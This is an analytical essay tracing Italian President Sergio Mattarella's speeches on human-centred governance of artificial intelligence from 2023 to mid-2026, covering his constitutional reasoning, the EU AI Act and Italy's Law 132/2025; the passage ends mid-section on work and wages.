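# Sergio Mattarella on human-centred governance of artificial intelligence

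## The Italian presidency and Mattarella's first warnings about AI, December 2023

Sergio Mattarella has been Italy's president and head of state since 2015. In December 2023 he began to speak at length about artificial intelligence (AI), and he has returned to the subject many times since. He wants elected institutions to write public rules for the technology, because he thinks a handful of private companies can already sway markets, politics and what people believe. His view is a form of human-centred AI, the idea that human dignity, freedom and rights should come first in developing and using AI, and that people should stay responsible for the decisions.

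Mattarella came to the presidency as a constitutional lawyer. *The President Sergio Mattarella*, the official biography from the Quirinale (the presidential palace in Rome), records that he taught parliamentary law at the University of Palermo until 1983, when he entered the Chamber of Deputies as a Christian Democrat. He served there until 2008, held several ministries, and was elected to the Constitutional Court by Parliament in 2011. He was elected President on 31 January 2015, in the fourth round of voting, with 655 votes from 995 voters (Deloy, 2015, *Sergio Mattarella is the new President of the Italian Republic*). He won a second term on 29 January 2022.

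The biography leaves out his resignation as education minister in July 1990. According to l'Unità's *Il governo interrotto dagli spot* (1990), the crisis began when the governing majority resisted a European Community directive on television advertising. The newspaper belonged to the Communist opposition and was not a neutral source. A day later, l'Unità (1990) reported that the prime minister, Giulio Andreotti, had taken 45 seconds to tell the Chamber that Mattarella and four other ministers had left and to name their successors. Deloy writes that Mattarella considered the broadcasting bill a gift to the media owner Silvio Berlusconi. Mattarella does not connect this episode to his later views on technology companies in the 2023 speeches, though a reader might.

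The presidency gives Mattarella a platform but few powers, so when he calls for rules on AI, he is asking others to write them. According to the Chamber of Deputies' *The Constitution of the Republic of Italy* (2023), the official English text, members of Parliament and regional delegates elect the President for seven years. He represents national unity and may send messages to Parliament. He also promulgates, or signs into law, the bills that Parliament passes. He may first send a bill back with his reasons and ask for a new vote, but he must sign it if both houses pass it again. Article 71 does not include the President among those who may propose laws. Parliament and the Government define foreign policy, as Mattarella (2023) reminded Italy's diplomats in *Intervento alla XVI Conferenza delle Ambasciatrici e degli Ambasciatori d'Italia*.

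### Two thoughts that had not yet met

Mattarella had mentioned AI in passing in earlier speeches. On Labour Day 2019, in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla celebrazione della Festa*, Mattarella (2019) observed that digital technology, AI and robotics were eliminating some occupations and creating others. He said that purely defensive positions were not enough and that Italy needed tools to guide the change to society's benefit. He suggested taxation as one such tool, since Italian taxes on earned income were among the highest in the developed world.

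Mattarella's tone was darker in mid-December 2023. On 15 December, he told the foreign diplomats accredited in Rome that the governance of AI was among the global threats, like pandemics and nuclear proliferation, that states can only meet together. He praised the European Union's work on AI standards as good practice for the whole international community. Three days later, he warned the Italian ambassadors about manipulated information, intrusion into private life, upheaval in how economies produce things, and a wider gap between rich and poor. He said that together these risks threatened the ability of democratic systems to endure.

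Earlier in that speech, without mentioning AI, he had contrasted "democratic sovereignty" with the de facto sovereignty that some "over the top" companies claim. This is a telecommunications term for firms that deliver their services over networks other companies own. In his view, such firms believe they have a right to dictate rules. On 20 December he combined his concerns about AI and about these companies in one argument.

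### The address of 20 December

Each December the President gives an address at the Quirinale to politicians, officials and civil society. In the 2023 address, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella in occasione della cerimonia*, Mattarella (2023) began with the after-effects of the pandemic, the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, floods in Emilia-Romagna and Tuscany, and growing inequality. He thought it a mistake to treat these as separate misfortunes. Together with new technologies, above all AI, he saw them as a "hairpin bend" in history. He said the upheaval could far exceed that of the first industrial revolution because it is deeper, faster and global. He gave no data for this comparison, which would be hard to test.

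He began with the benefits, saying that AI helps doctors diagnose disease and treat illnesses that once seemed incurable. New technologies could also help with energy, farming, the shift to ecologically sustainable growth and the fight against hunger. These examples matter to the rest of the speech because they rule out rejecting AI altogether.

Mattarella then turned to work. He cited unnamed "recent studies" predicting that generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) could at least partially automate a large share of existing jobs. He said new jobs would certainly appear, but called their number and quality "absolutely unpredictable". He concluded that, however many appear, some sectors will shrink and the people in them will need retraining and new jobs.

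Mattarella then said that a few large multinationals have, in practice, exclusive control of the most advanced technologies. He said they also hold enormous quantities of personal data, some of it obtained by deceit, and can influence markets, including what they themselves call the market of politics. He named no company and gave no figures. He conceded that the dominant firms will probably always be very large, because hardly anyone else has the skills, data, infrastructure and money the work requires. That gave him little reason to ask for smaller companies, and he instead asked for rules on what they may do, "not obstacles but rules to safeguard citizens", so that a few groups cannot shape everyone's life and democracy itself.

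The phrase responds to the common complaint that regulation holds back innovation, but does not fully answer it, because a rule that protects personal data is an obstacle for a firm that makes its money from that data. Mattarella plainly thinks the protection justifies the obstacle, but he does not weigh the two in the speech.

Mattarella also warns about false images. People can already doctor a statement or a video by isolating phrases and re-editing the footage, in ways that viewers hardly notice. With AI they can produce whole scenes that look credible but are entirely deceptive. If this spreads, he argues, people may end up living in "parallel dimensions" where nobody can tell truth from manipulation. They would then lose their critical judgement, and with it the freedom on which each person's rights rest. He therefore fears more than people believing individual lies. Citizens who cannot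 check anything can still vote and speak, but they can no longer do so independently.

He therefore concluded that regulation is necessary and urgent. He said the main difficulty was the size and influence of the companies, which had presumed "on several occasions" to dictate rules when they ought to be subject to them, but he gave no examples. He approved of the European Union's recent initiative on AI because it addresses the protection of privacy and freedom. The European Commission had proposed that law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and the European Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in June 2023 (Di Nenno, 2023, *AI Act*).

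He then asked his listeners to picture the world of George Orwell's *1984* and to imagine a twentieth-century dictatorship using these technologies. Until then he had described a danger from companies, but Orwell's tyrant is a state. The comparison therefore widens the argument, perhaps more than he intended, because rules that restrained only companies would not stop governments from using the same tools. He said that the preconditions of citizens' sovereignty were at stake.

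The speech then turned to tax and to private power in general. Citing the EU Tax Observatory, a research body, Mattarella said that American companies had booked more than half of their revenues in tax havens in 2022, compared with almost nothing in 1970. He spoke of private militias that fight wars, and of oligarchs who compete in space, under the sea, in satellites and in social media platforms and behave more and more like "counter-powers". He recalled that great corporations had also imposed their will on governments in earlier centuries, until democracy ended governments' dependence on them. In this context, AI is one of several cases of power moving out of the reach of voters, and the same remedy applies to all of them. Democratic representative institutions must take the decisions that affect social life and liberty, and financial groups may pursue their interests within the rules.

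The first practical opportunity to act would come in 2024, when Italy would chair the G7, the group of seven large advanced democracies. Mattarella counted AI regulation among the issues on which Italy could promote better solutions.

### The end-of-year message

Eleven days later, on the evening of 31 December, Mattarella spoke to a much larger audience in the President's televised end-of-year message. *Messaggio di fine anno del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (Mattarella, 2023) is mostly about war, violence against women, low pay and the disorientation of the young. Only a few sentences concern AI, but they are denser than anything in his earlier, longer speech.

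Mattarella said that technology has always changed economic and social arrangements, and that now, "with artificial intelligence feeding itself", it is generating "unstoppable progress". The English wording is from *AI a revolution, let it remain human* (2023), by the Italian news agency ANSA. He did not explain what he meant by "feeding itself". The phrase could refer to AI systems that help to design better ones, which researchers have long discussed, or just as plausibly to the data and money that come from using AI and help to build more of it. Nothing else in the message shows which he meant, so it would be rash to credit him with a technical claim.

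Mattarella called the moment a great historical leap and said, "We must ensure that the revolution we are experiencing remains human." ANSA opened its story by saying that the revolution should stay human "as far as possible", a qualification Mattarella did not make. He immediately defined "human" as placed within a tradition of civilisation that has the person, and the person's dignity, as its indispensable pillar. This definition provides a standard for judging what the technology does to people, but does not yet establish who should control it.

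Later in the address, he told viewers that the free vote, rather than answering a poll or being on social media, decides the country's direction. Holders of public office, he said, must guarantee freedom from improper control by anyone, "managers of artificial intelligence or of power", who might presume to steer public feeling. The quoted phrase covers both dangers of 20 December, the company and the Orwellian state.

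Mattarella used the verb *orientare*, "to steer", in both texts. In the address to the institutions, he said that society must read the change under way in order to steer it. In the televised message, he used the verb for something nobody may do to public feeling. Together, the texts come close to a rule that institutions may steer the technology, but neither they nor companies may use it to steer citizens. He never stated it in those terms, and it would be quite a demanding rule for governments as well as firms.

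### Rights that come before the state

Shortly before the lines on AI, Mattarella pointed out that the Constitution uses the verb "recognise" for rights, which means that human rights existed before the state. Lawyers have long made this point. A state that grants a right may think it can take it back, but if the state only acknowledges a right that people already had, no majority can properly abolish it, and no government can hand it over to a company in exchange for investment or convenience.

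Mattarella himself applied part of this to AI. He moved from the word "recognise" to the idea that a democracy depends on its capacity to listen, then to the elderly, students, women and migrants whose rights call for attention, and then to the need to understand the direction and speed of technological change. He raised AI under this last point, with the dignity of the person as the test. The further claim that companies, like governments, may not bargain rights away is an interpretation, though his pairing of those who manage AI with those who manage power supports it well.

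He did not cite any article of the Constitution when discussing AI in either speech, although on 18 December he cited Article 11, on the repudiation of war, by number. Several articles nevertheless match his argument closely in the Chamber of Deputies' translation. Under Article 2 the Republic "recognises and guarantees the inviolable rights of the person", and he evidently had this text in mind when he spoke of the verb. His phrase about the sovereignty of citizens echoes Article 1, under which sovereignty belongs to the people. Article 3 declares equal social dignity and obliges the Republic to remove economic and social obstacles to the full development of the person. This gives his fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor a constitutional basis, but the connection is an inference.

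The Constitution gives firmer support on work. Article 1 founds the Republic on work, Article 4 recognises a right to it, and Article 35 obliges the Republic to attend to workers' training, which is very nearly what Mattarella asked for on 20 December. In the 2019 speech he had invoked the Constitution's recognition of work as a social good before discussing AI and retraining.

Article 41 may be the most useful article of all, though Mattarella did not mention it. Under it, private enterprise is free, but nobody may conduct it in a way that harms safety, liberty or human dignity, and the law must provide suitable checks. A court cannot work out what a company abroad owes to a user in Palermo solely from the principle, in the remark about "recognise", that a right precedes the state. Parliament has to pass a law, and Article 41 gives it the authority to do so.

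Article 21 is more awkward for him. It guarantees everyone the right to express their thoughts freely by any means, and it bars authorisation or censorship of the press. The freedom to reach sources that nobody has manipulated, which Mattarella listed on 20 December, is consistent with the article's purpose, but a badly drafted law against fabricated content could violate its text. Neither speech discussed what such a law could restrict without doing so.

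### What he shares with Pope Francis

The Holy See released Pope Francis's *Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace* (2023) on 14 December, six days before Mattarella's address at the Quirinale. It overlaps heavily with Mattarella's concerns. In the full text, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), Francis makes human dignity a criterion for judging technologies before anyone uses them. He warns about disinformation, and that knowledge and wealth may gather in a few hands, with grave risks for democratic societies, while automation may enrich a few and impoverish many. He also does not assume that the designers of algorithms will behave ethically of their own accord, which is Mattarella's reason for wanting rules.

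The dates suggest that the papal text on AI could have influenced Mattarella, and he thanked the Pope for his teaching in the televised message. But he did not mention the text in either December speech, and both men drew on a Catholic social tradition about the person and the limits of economic power that long predates AI.

The differences between Francis and Mattarella are more informative. Francis grounds dignity in creation by God and criticises a mentality that tries to overcome every limit through technology. He discusses autonomous weapons at length, which Mattarella did not mention when he spoke about AI on 20 and 31 December. He also urges states to adopt a binding international treaty on AI. The constitutional side of the argument is Mattarella's own: the sovereignty of citizens, the vote, companies that behave as lawmakers, the link with tax avoidance, and the claim that representative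 institutions must decide.

On New Year's Day, Mattarella replied to the Pope in *Message to celebrate the 57th World Day of Peace*. He addressed the danger of AI in weapons and fully supported the call to humanise the new technologies. He asked for "global governance mechanisms" to make sure that technology serves human beings and that they control it. This added human control to the standard of dignity he had set the night before. He did not repeat the request for a binding treaty. The letter does not explain why, but the reason may be that he ratifies treaties as head of state and does not negotiate them.

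### Steering what cannot be stopped

Even if progress in AI is unstoppable, politics can still steer it. Nobody could have stopped electricity, but parliaments decided who could sell it and how safe the wiring had to be. Mattarella's words are consistent with this view. On 20 December he said that the line between true and false, and between justice and injustice, "depends on our choices", and on 31 December he warned against resignation.

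The reply works better for AI as a whole than for particular uses or products. To steer a technology, a government must sometimes forbid a use or hold back a product until its maker has shown that it is safe. Without these powers, its "rules to safeguard citizens" are only advice, but having them means that it can stop some of the progress. The most charitable reading is that Mattarella meant the general advance of AI and not any particular system, but he did not say so, and a company seeking to escape regulation could quote "unstoppable" in its defence. Francis avoided the problem because a test of dignity before a technology is used leaves room to refuse it.

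Mattarella's description of the industry is also hard to reconcile with the word. He had told the institutions that only an extremely small number of organisations can assemble the data, infrastructure and money that advanced AI requires. An activity with so few participants ought to be easier to supervise, or even halt, than one spread across thousands of workshops. The difficulty he described on 20 December was political, because the firms are powerful enough to resist. That is a serious reason to doubt that governments will act, but it does not mean that they cannot, and his case for public rules depends on this distinction. The firms' power also helps to explain why he looked beyond Italy, to the European Union and the G7, for rules that companies of this size would have to obey.

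## 2024 and 2025: disinformation, schools, European rules and Italy's AI law

The EU's AI Act came first. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It regulates AI by use, with stricter requirements for uses that could do more harm. It bans some practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them worse in an unrelated part of life. For high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, the software's maker must manage the risks, check the quality of the data and design the product so that a person can oversee and overrule it. The EU postponed these high-risk duties in 2026. Some other uses require disclosure. For example, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated image or recording, must say that it is artificial. The lowest-risk uses, such as spam filtering, carry practically no new duties.

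Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers must document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

The Act only partly matches what Mattarella had asked for in December 2023. On privacy it adds little, because an EU regulation of 2016 already protects personal data, though it forbids building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. It does more for freedom of judgement, by banning techniques that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions and classifying systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk. The deepfake rule addresses his fear of "parallel dimensions", but it depends on people labelling the videos they make, which forgers won't do.

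The AI Act matches Mattarella's concerns least closely on dominant firms. Its heaviest duties depend on a model's capability, which the Act roughly estimates from the computing power used in training. The developer's market share, how much data it holds and where it pays tax don't affect these duties, so they fall on dominant firms mainly because those firms build the largest models. The Act also exempts military and national-security uses, so it only partly covers the Orwellian state he described in his 2023 address.

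### Bari and the students, autumn 2024

On 20 October 2024 Mattarella opened a festival of Italy's regions in Bari, whose title was a question about which skills would close the country's digital and environmental gaps. A month earlier, in a short message to a business conference on the future of work, he had called training and professional advancement cornerstones of a person's fulfilment (Mattarella, 2024, *Messaggio del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella*). At the festival he hardly mentioned skills, but devoted about a third of his speech to AI, much of it in the form of questions (Mattarella, 2024, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di apertura*).

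Mattarella asked which decisions must stay firmly in people's hands and which they can delegate to a supercomputer. He also asked whether a machine could really replace a doctor treating the sick or a judge writing a judgment. He doubted it because every person and every situation in life is unrepeatable. But doctors and judges also use guidelines and precedents, which treat new cases as similar to old ones, so uniqueness alone does not settle who should decide. It is a better argument for keeping somebody in charge who can notice when a case does not fit and who has to answer for the result.

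He also asked who should set the rules that protect citizens' liberty, and offered the EU's declaration on digital rights and principles as a first answer. This was an odd choice, because the 2022 declaration is a political statement that creates no enforceable duties, and he did not mention the AI Act, which was already law. He then dismissed relying on platform owners' unilateral declarations of good intentions. That objection is fair, but it also applies to some extent to declarations by governments.

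The rest of the passage is more hopeful than the 2023 address. AI could help manage water and transport, and telemedicine could reach patients in the poorest countries. He wanted technology to narrow social and economic gaps, and he wanted many more people to take part in governing the change instead of only experiencing its effects.

On 15 November Mattarella took questions from secondary-school pupils in Rome, at the anniversary of an organisation that brings newspapers into classrooms. According to the transcript in Il Corriere del Giorno's *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica alla cerimonia in occasione del venticinquesimo anniversario* (2024), the first two questions concerned digital information in general. He said that informing oneself, and so avoiding manipulation, is a democratic right that separates a citizen from a mere user. He then asked for rules that guarantee full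 freedom to inform, which he called the oxygen of democratic life, and for rules that protect people from deliberately falsified news, obscure sources and data taken in breach of privacy. In December 2023 he had passed over the conflict between these aims. This time he named both aims, but he still did not say who would decide that a story is false.

His examples of people trapped in closed circuits of opinion had little to do with AI. He said that some people still believe the Earth is flat, and that doctors worry about the return of measles and whooping cough now that people trust the web as they would a family doctor.

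AI itself came up in the third question, from a pupil worried about conformity. Mattarella had reread an 1824 satire by the poet Giacomo Leopardi, in which an imaginary academy offers prizes for building the perfect friend, the virtuous man and the ideal woman. He took it as an early warning about dehumanisation. He also rejected the common view that computers are neutral and that everything depends on the user. To ride a moped you get a licence and learn the highway code, he said, but a computer's results depend on how somebody has built its "mode of reasoning", and users need to understand this to ask it good questions.

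This is true of AI systems, whose answers depend on data and training that their developers chose. It is a lot to expect of a pupil, though, since even the developers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches an answer. The remark is therefore at least as good an argument for regulating developers as for teaching media literacy. He ended by mentioning AI's "extraordinary opportunities" in medicine and describing human intelligence as the kind that has awareness and conscience.

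### December 2024: the owners more than the technology

A month later, Mattarella hardly mentioned AI in his speeches. He named it once in his address to the institutions on 17 December 2024, when he told young people that AI, digital technology and permanent "connection" are of great value, provided that people do not lose the measure of their humanity. He did not name it in his televised end-of-year message two weeks later, although in the previous year's message he had said that the revolution must remain human. In the 2024 message, he said that science and new technologies open up cures for diseases once thought incurable, while patients in Italy wait months for tests that could save their lives, and that the web often feeds bullying and the wish for easy success.

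On 17 December he spoke at much greater length about the people who own the technology. He said that very few people hold enormous capital, technological power and data, which he called the new oil of the digital age. He said, without giving a source, that these owners earn well over 500 times a worker's pay. Some had taken him to mean a single person, but he said he meant several and "not only one". He also said that large companies dictate terms to markets and try to escape regulation, beginning with tax. In his view, the modern state rests on a monopoly of military force and of money, and private financial powers now challenge both.

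He also made it clearer than in 2023 that the danger can come from states as well as companies. He cited the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that people need freedom to stop the state from abusing its power, and need the state to stop others from abusing that freedom. When he praised Italy's G7 presidency for seeking dialogue, particularly with the global South, he did not mention AI, though he had once hoped the G7 would produce better solutions on it.

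### Marseille and the choice before Europe

Mattarella took the argument about private power to France on 5 February 2025, when the University of Aix-Marseille gave him an honorary doctorate. In the Quirinale's text of his address, *L'ordine internazionale tra regole, cooperazione, competizione e nuovi espansionismi* (Mattarella, 2025), he spoke of "neo-feudal lords of the third millennium", new corsairs who hope to be granted lordships in the public sphere and to run parts of cyberspace and outer space, which are common goods. He called them "almost usurpers" of democratic sovereignty. Unlike a pirate, a corsair plunders with a government's licence, so the image also implies criticism of the states that grant the licences.

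He then applied the same feudal language to Europe, which he said was squeezed between oligarchies and autocracies and could hope at most for a "happy vassalage" unless it acted for itself. He asked whether Europeans wanted to be "protected" or to be "protagonists". The Union, he said, consists of small states and of states that have not yet understood that they are small. He recalled that the Italian city-states of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, each absorbed in defending its own identity, never reached critical mass and so suffered invasion and partition.

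The Quirinale's text of the Marseille speech does not mention AI. La Voce di New York, an Italian-language newspaper, nevertheless reported that Mattarella had used the ceremony to praise AI's potential and to warn that without guidance it could become an instrument of discrimination. Much of what the article attributes to him matches the speeches of December 2023, and other quotations about AI attributed to the Marseille speech probably also come from elsewhere. The speech applies to AI only by extension, because most leading AI companies are outside Europe and European institutions depend on their products.

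### Do the rules burden the wrong firms?

That dependence is also the basis of the main objection to the AI Act. Critics say that Europe has few leading AI companies and has chosen to regulate the ones it has, while the real power lies in the United States and China. The Act does cover foreign companies, since it applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, wherever they are based. The economic objection is harder to answer, because lawyers, tests and paperwork cost a start-up far more, relative to its income, than they cost a large company, and rules alone don't create European competitors.

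Mattarella has not answered these critics directly, but he came close on three occasions in 2025. One was a symposium on competitiveness in Coimbra, Portugal, on 14 May, where Mattarella (2025), in *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al XVIII Simposio Cotec Europa*, said that standing still was no longer an option. He named generative AI once, in a list of emerging technologies that need so much investment that Europeans can only build the industries together. He also praised the report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former prime minister, taking up its case for scale and investment but not Draghi's complaint about the weight of EU rules on young technology firms.

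In September, Mattarella told the Ambrosetti Forum, a business gathering at Cernobbio, that the world needs Europe, among other things to establish rules that bring the "overwhelming weight of global corporations" back to the common good (*Video message from the President of the Republic Sergio Mattarella*). He compared these corporations to the trading companies of the Indies. The comparison partly supports his case, because governments eventually took back those companies' powers. But the British state could do this with the East India Company because the company was British. Today's largest AI firms are not based in Europe, so Europe can only set conditions for selling in its market.

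The fullest reply came in Mattarella's address to the institutions on 19 December 2025. In three sentences on AI, he noted its very high demand for energy, conceded that Europe seemed to be lagging behind, and said that the Union's countries together had the resources to create an "original, transparent, secure and rights-conscious model" of it. Taken together, these speeches amount to a case for both regulating foreign companies and building European ones. He accepts that the power lies elsewhere but thinks Europe can change that. He gave no cost or timetable, and did not say whether a system built to respect rights could keep up with rivals built under looser rules, so that part of the objection remains unanswered.

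### Naples, 22 September 2025

Mattarella's most practical remarks on AI in these two years were for schoolchildren. *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella alla cerimonia di inaugurazione* (Mattarella, 2025), his speech opening the school year in Naples on 22 September 2025, began with digital technology as a whole. He said many young people know that they must use its tools and not let the tools use them. Careless use, he said, can make everyone the same, and pupils need enough critical ability to choose independently and to feel like a person and not "a copy of others".

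That was also why he talked about friendship. He said that nobody can find fulfilment alone in a purely virtual world, and that ideas and feelings arise when people are together, "looking each other in the eye". In this argument, school matters as a place where children meet, apart from what they learn there.

Mattarella added that AI puts even more at stake because it tests study, homework, analysis and "thought itself". He warned that pupils who hand their homework over to AI take a shortcut to cultural poverty and let their own intelligence fall asleep, and that the tool can then gain power over them. But he also called AI a precious opportunity to extend human abilities, provided pupils challenge it and measure its output against their own intelligence.

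This is sensible advice, and more exact than most of what he has said about keeping AI human. But it assumes that pupils can already judge what AI produces, and a child who has never written an essay has no way to judge a chatbot's. A sixteen-year-old who has written one can learn a good deal from comparing the two. The condition therefore implies that pupils should work first alone and then with AI, though he did not say this explicitly. He also did not say whether schools should limit the use of AI.

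### Law 132/2025

When Mattarella spoke in Naples, Parliament had just passed a bill on AI. According to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented the bill, the Senate passed it on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June. The amendments sent it back to the Senate, which gave final approval on 17 September. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *Italian Law no. 132/2025* (2025), describes it as the first national AI law in the European Union.

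Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the verbatim record of that sitting, describes changes the Chamber had made to the bill. Senator Rosa, who presented the bill, cited a new clause protecting democratic debate and a requirement of parental consent for minors. The Chamber had also dropped a rule that AI systems for public use must run on servers in Italy. Senator Camusso, of the opposition Democratic Party, called the bill a lost opportunity. She said that only 4.7 per cent of Italian firms with more than ten employees invest in AI and that the debate had ignored the training of people already at work. Senator Spagnolli, from a group representing Italy's autonomous regions, dismissed the bill as a small bureaucratic exercise. He quoted Plato's warning that writing would weaken memory and feared that AI would likewise weaken reflection. Five days later, Mattarella said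 something similar about homework.

*Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), Italy's AI law, begins by promoting a correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension", the Italian legal phrase for human-centred. Article 3 requires developers and users to respect people's autonomy and power of decision, and to ensure human oversight and intervention. Under Article 7, AI may support diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but the decision always stays with the doctor. Article 15 reserves for judges every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence. Articles 7 and 15 answer the two questions Mattarella had asked in Bari.

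Under Article 3, the use of AI must not prejudice the democratic conduct of institutions and politics, or the freedom of public debate from unlawful interference "by whomever caused", which covers governments as well as companies. Article 6 excludes national security and defence from the law's scope, but this clause and the rights in the Constitution still apply to them. In this respect the Italian law goes a little further than the AI Act in addressing the danger Mattarella had illustrated with Orwell.

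The law changes less for companies. Article 3 also states that the law creates no obligations beyond the AI Act's for AI systems and general-purpose models, so most of its principles guide interpretation and give firms few new duties. Some provisions do have a practical effect. Children under fourteen need a parent's consent to use AI, employers must tell workers when they use it, and the labour ministry gets an observatory to track AI's effect on jobs. Article 26 makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading deceptive AI-made images or recordings of them without their consent. Because the offence requires an injured person, it is easier to reconcile with freedom of expression than a general ban on false content would be.

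### What the signature means

Mattarella promulgated the law on 23 September 2025, the day after the Naples speech, and it took effect on 10 October. His signature does not show that he approved of the law, though much of it resembles what he had been asking for. Ten months earlier, he had told students in Rome that people appeal to the President not to sign a law because it is wrong, or conclude from his signature that he agrees with it. "Both statements are wrong," he said, in the English version of Il Sole 24 Ore.

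According to the transcript from Il Corriere del Giorno, he had more than once promulgated a law that he thought mistaken, because the two houses had passed it and legislative choices belong to them. He may refuse only when a text plainly conflicts with the Constitution. A doubt is not enough, because the Constitutional Court resolves doubts. Under the nineteenth-century Albertine Statute, the king had to give laws his "sanction", declaring that he agreed with them. The President of a republic has no such power. His signature on Law 132/2025 therefore shows that he saw no evident breach of the Constitution in it, but not whether he thinks it is a good law.

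Mattarella has made no known public comment on the law. He did not mention it in Naples, when the bill was awaiting his signature, or in the December address, where he discussed a European model of AI at some length by his standards. In his end-of-year message of 31 December 2025, he did not mention AI. He devoted most of the message to peace and to the Republic's eightieth anniversary, and referred only to "the technological revolutions that affect our lives", in a list that also included the climate, pandemics and terrorism.

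## January to July 2026: work, journalism and the power of a few companies

Mattarella left AI out of his New Year's Eve message but spoke about it several times between January and July 2026. He usually discussed it in relation to work, most fully in a speech in Venice on 17 June, and otherwise in relation to journalism.

On 21 March he sent a message to a Florence conference of the Cavalieri del Lavoro, business people who hold a state honour for their achievements. In *Il messaggio del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (2026) he called the spread of AI "an opportunity to be governed". He said the aim should be to make the most of people's skills, so that the labour market becomes more dynamic and inclusive. He did not tell these employers what they should do differently.

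He went further in his Labour Day speech in Pontedera on 30 April, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella* (2026), where he said that faster technological change transforms work rather than eliminating it. He had been less confident in December 2023, when he called the number and quality of new jobs unpredictable, and he offered no evidence for the change. He also warned that the transformation could devalue work. For instance, a translator who now corrects a machine's drafts may still have a job but with lower pay and less say over the result, a loss that employment figures would not show.

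Mattarella mentioned AI only near the end of the Pontedera speech. He quoted Carlo Cattaneo, a nineteenth-century political thinker, who wrote in 1845 that scientific discoveries were becoming linked to the labours of the workshop and raising them to "high dignity". Mattarella thought the same could apply to AI, with the person at the centre. But science alone did not raise the dignity of work in the nineteenth or twentieth century. Earlier in the speech, Mattarella himself had credited workers and trade unions with a leading part in building Italians' rights after the war.

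### The speech in Venice

COTEC is a group of three foundations that promote innovation in Spain, Italy and Portugal. According to The Diplomat in Spain's *King Felipe VI, at the COTEC Europe Summit* (2026), King Juan Carlos started the Spanish foundation in 1990, and the three countries' heads of state have met at a yearly summit since 2005. Mattarella had spoken at the 2025 summit in Coimbra. The Venice summit was about how to rethink work in the age of AI. Neither the foundations nor the heads of state can make law, but the foundations signed a memorandum there that, according to 9colonne's *Mattarella warns tech giants AI must not leave citizens as passive users*, is meant to safeguard workers' rights and guide the digital transition.

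In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec*, Mattarella began by saying that earlier technological revolutions mostly affected manual and repetitive tasks, whereas generative AI reaches writing, analysis, design, advice and support for decisions. This is broadly right. Computers had already replaced a lot of office work, such as bookkeeping and typing, but those tasks were repetitive too, and AI can now do some office work that is not repetitive.

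He then asked what values guide the computers that produce AI, and what goals somebody has programmed them to pursue. He said the standard for everyone in a free society is responsibility, by which he meant having to account for what one does. In Venice he was asking the people who build these computers to meet that standard. He had made a similar point to pupils in 2024, when he denied that computers are neutral.

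He was more cautious about jobs than he had been in Pontedera, and spoke of a potential loss of existing ones. He gave more attention to inequality within and between countries. He argued that AI largely acts as an accelerator for those who already have capital, energy, infrastructure, data and advanced skills, so the gap between them and everyone else could grow. Unlike much of what he had said about AI before, this is a claim about how the technology works in an economy that evidence could count against.

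Energy is Mattarella's most recent addition to that list. In December 2025 he had mentioned AI's demand for energy as a drawback. Here it helps explain who can compete, since a country or company without cheap power will find it hard to run large models, however good its engineers are.

He then said that a very small number of private actors control the new technologies and are entering fields that until recently belonged to states and treaty-based international bodies, starting with outer space. He said they have become so powerful that they "claim to disregard, if not to override, every rule", in the English wording of Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI, Mattarella to the EU*. He called them self-styled actors of doubtful legitimacy and said they were producing a new international disorder. As in 2023, he did not name a company or a rule that one had broken.

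### A king in his own house

For Mattarella this raises a question of sovereignty, which he illustrated with a maxim he attributed to a brilliant Italian jurist of eight hundred years ago, *Quilibet in domo sua dicitur rex* ("everyone is called a king in his own house"). He said the principle had broken the absolute power of the states of the time. He added that this sovereignty does not extend to other people's houses or to shared spaces, though he saw a risk that it would.

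He therefore uses the maxim both to protect citizens at home, against companies and presumably governments as well, and to deny companies any authority beyond what they own. But a technology company could just as easily quote it. The company owns the servers, wrote the software and shows its terms to everyone who comes in, so it could argue that the platform is its house.

Mattarella would have to answer that some digital services are shared spaces, whoever owns the machines. He had said something like this in Marseille in 2025, when he called cyberspace a common good. The Venice speech offers a better reason, though he does not connect it to the maxim. He describes access to the most elementary services as a "new frontier of citizenship". If people need a private system to find a job or deal with a public office, they can't just leave when they dislike the owner's terms, so the system is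 more like a public road than a living room. This would justify strict rules for services that people can't avoid, and much lighter ones for the rest.

Shortly before, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), had given the audience a more concrete example, a suspension of access to the most advanced AI models over the previous weekend, which she called a reminder of "Europe's profound vulnerability". According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Lagarde says we are deeply vulnerable when it comes to AI*, she said the continent depends heavily on a handful of companies in a single country. Her example supports Mattarella's worry but also shows a weakness in his remedy. European rules can set requirements for how a company's model behaves in Europe, but they can't keep the model running if somebody elsewhere turns it off.

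### Why work is more than a wage

Mattarella clearly thinks that the threat to jobs is more than a threat to incomes. If lost income were the only problem, governments could solve it fairly simply, at least in principle, by taxing the companies that gain from AI and paying the people who lose. He explains in the Pontedera speech why this would not be enough.

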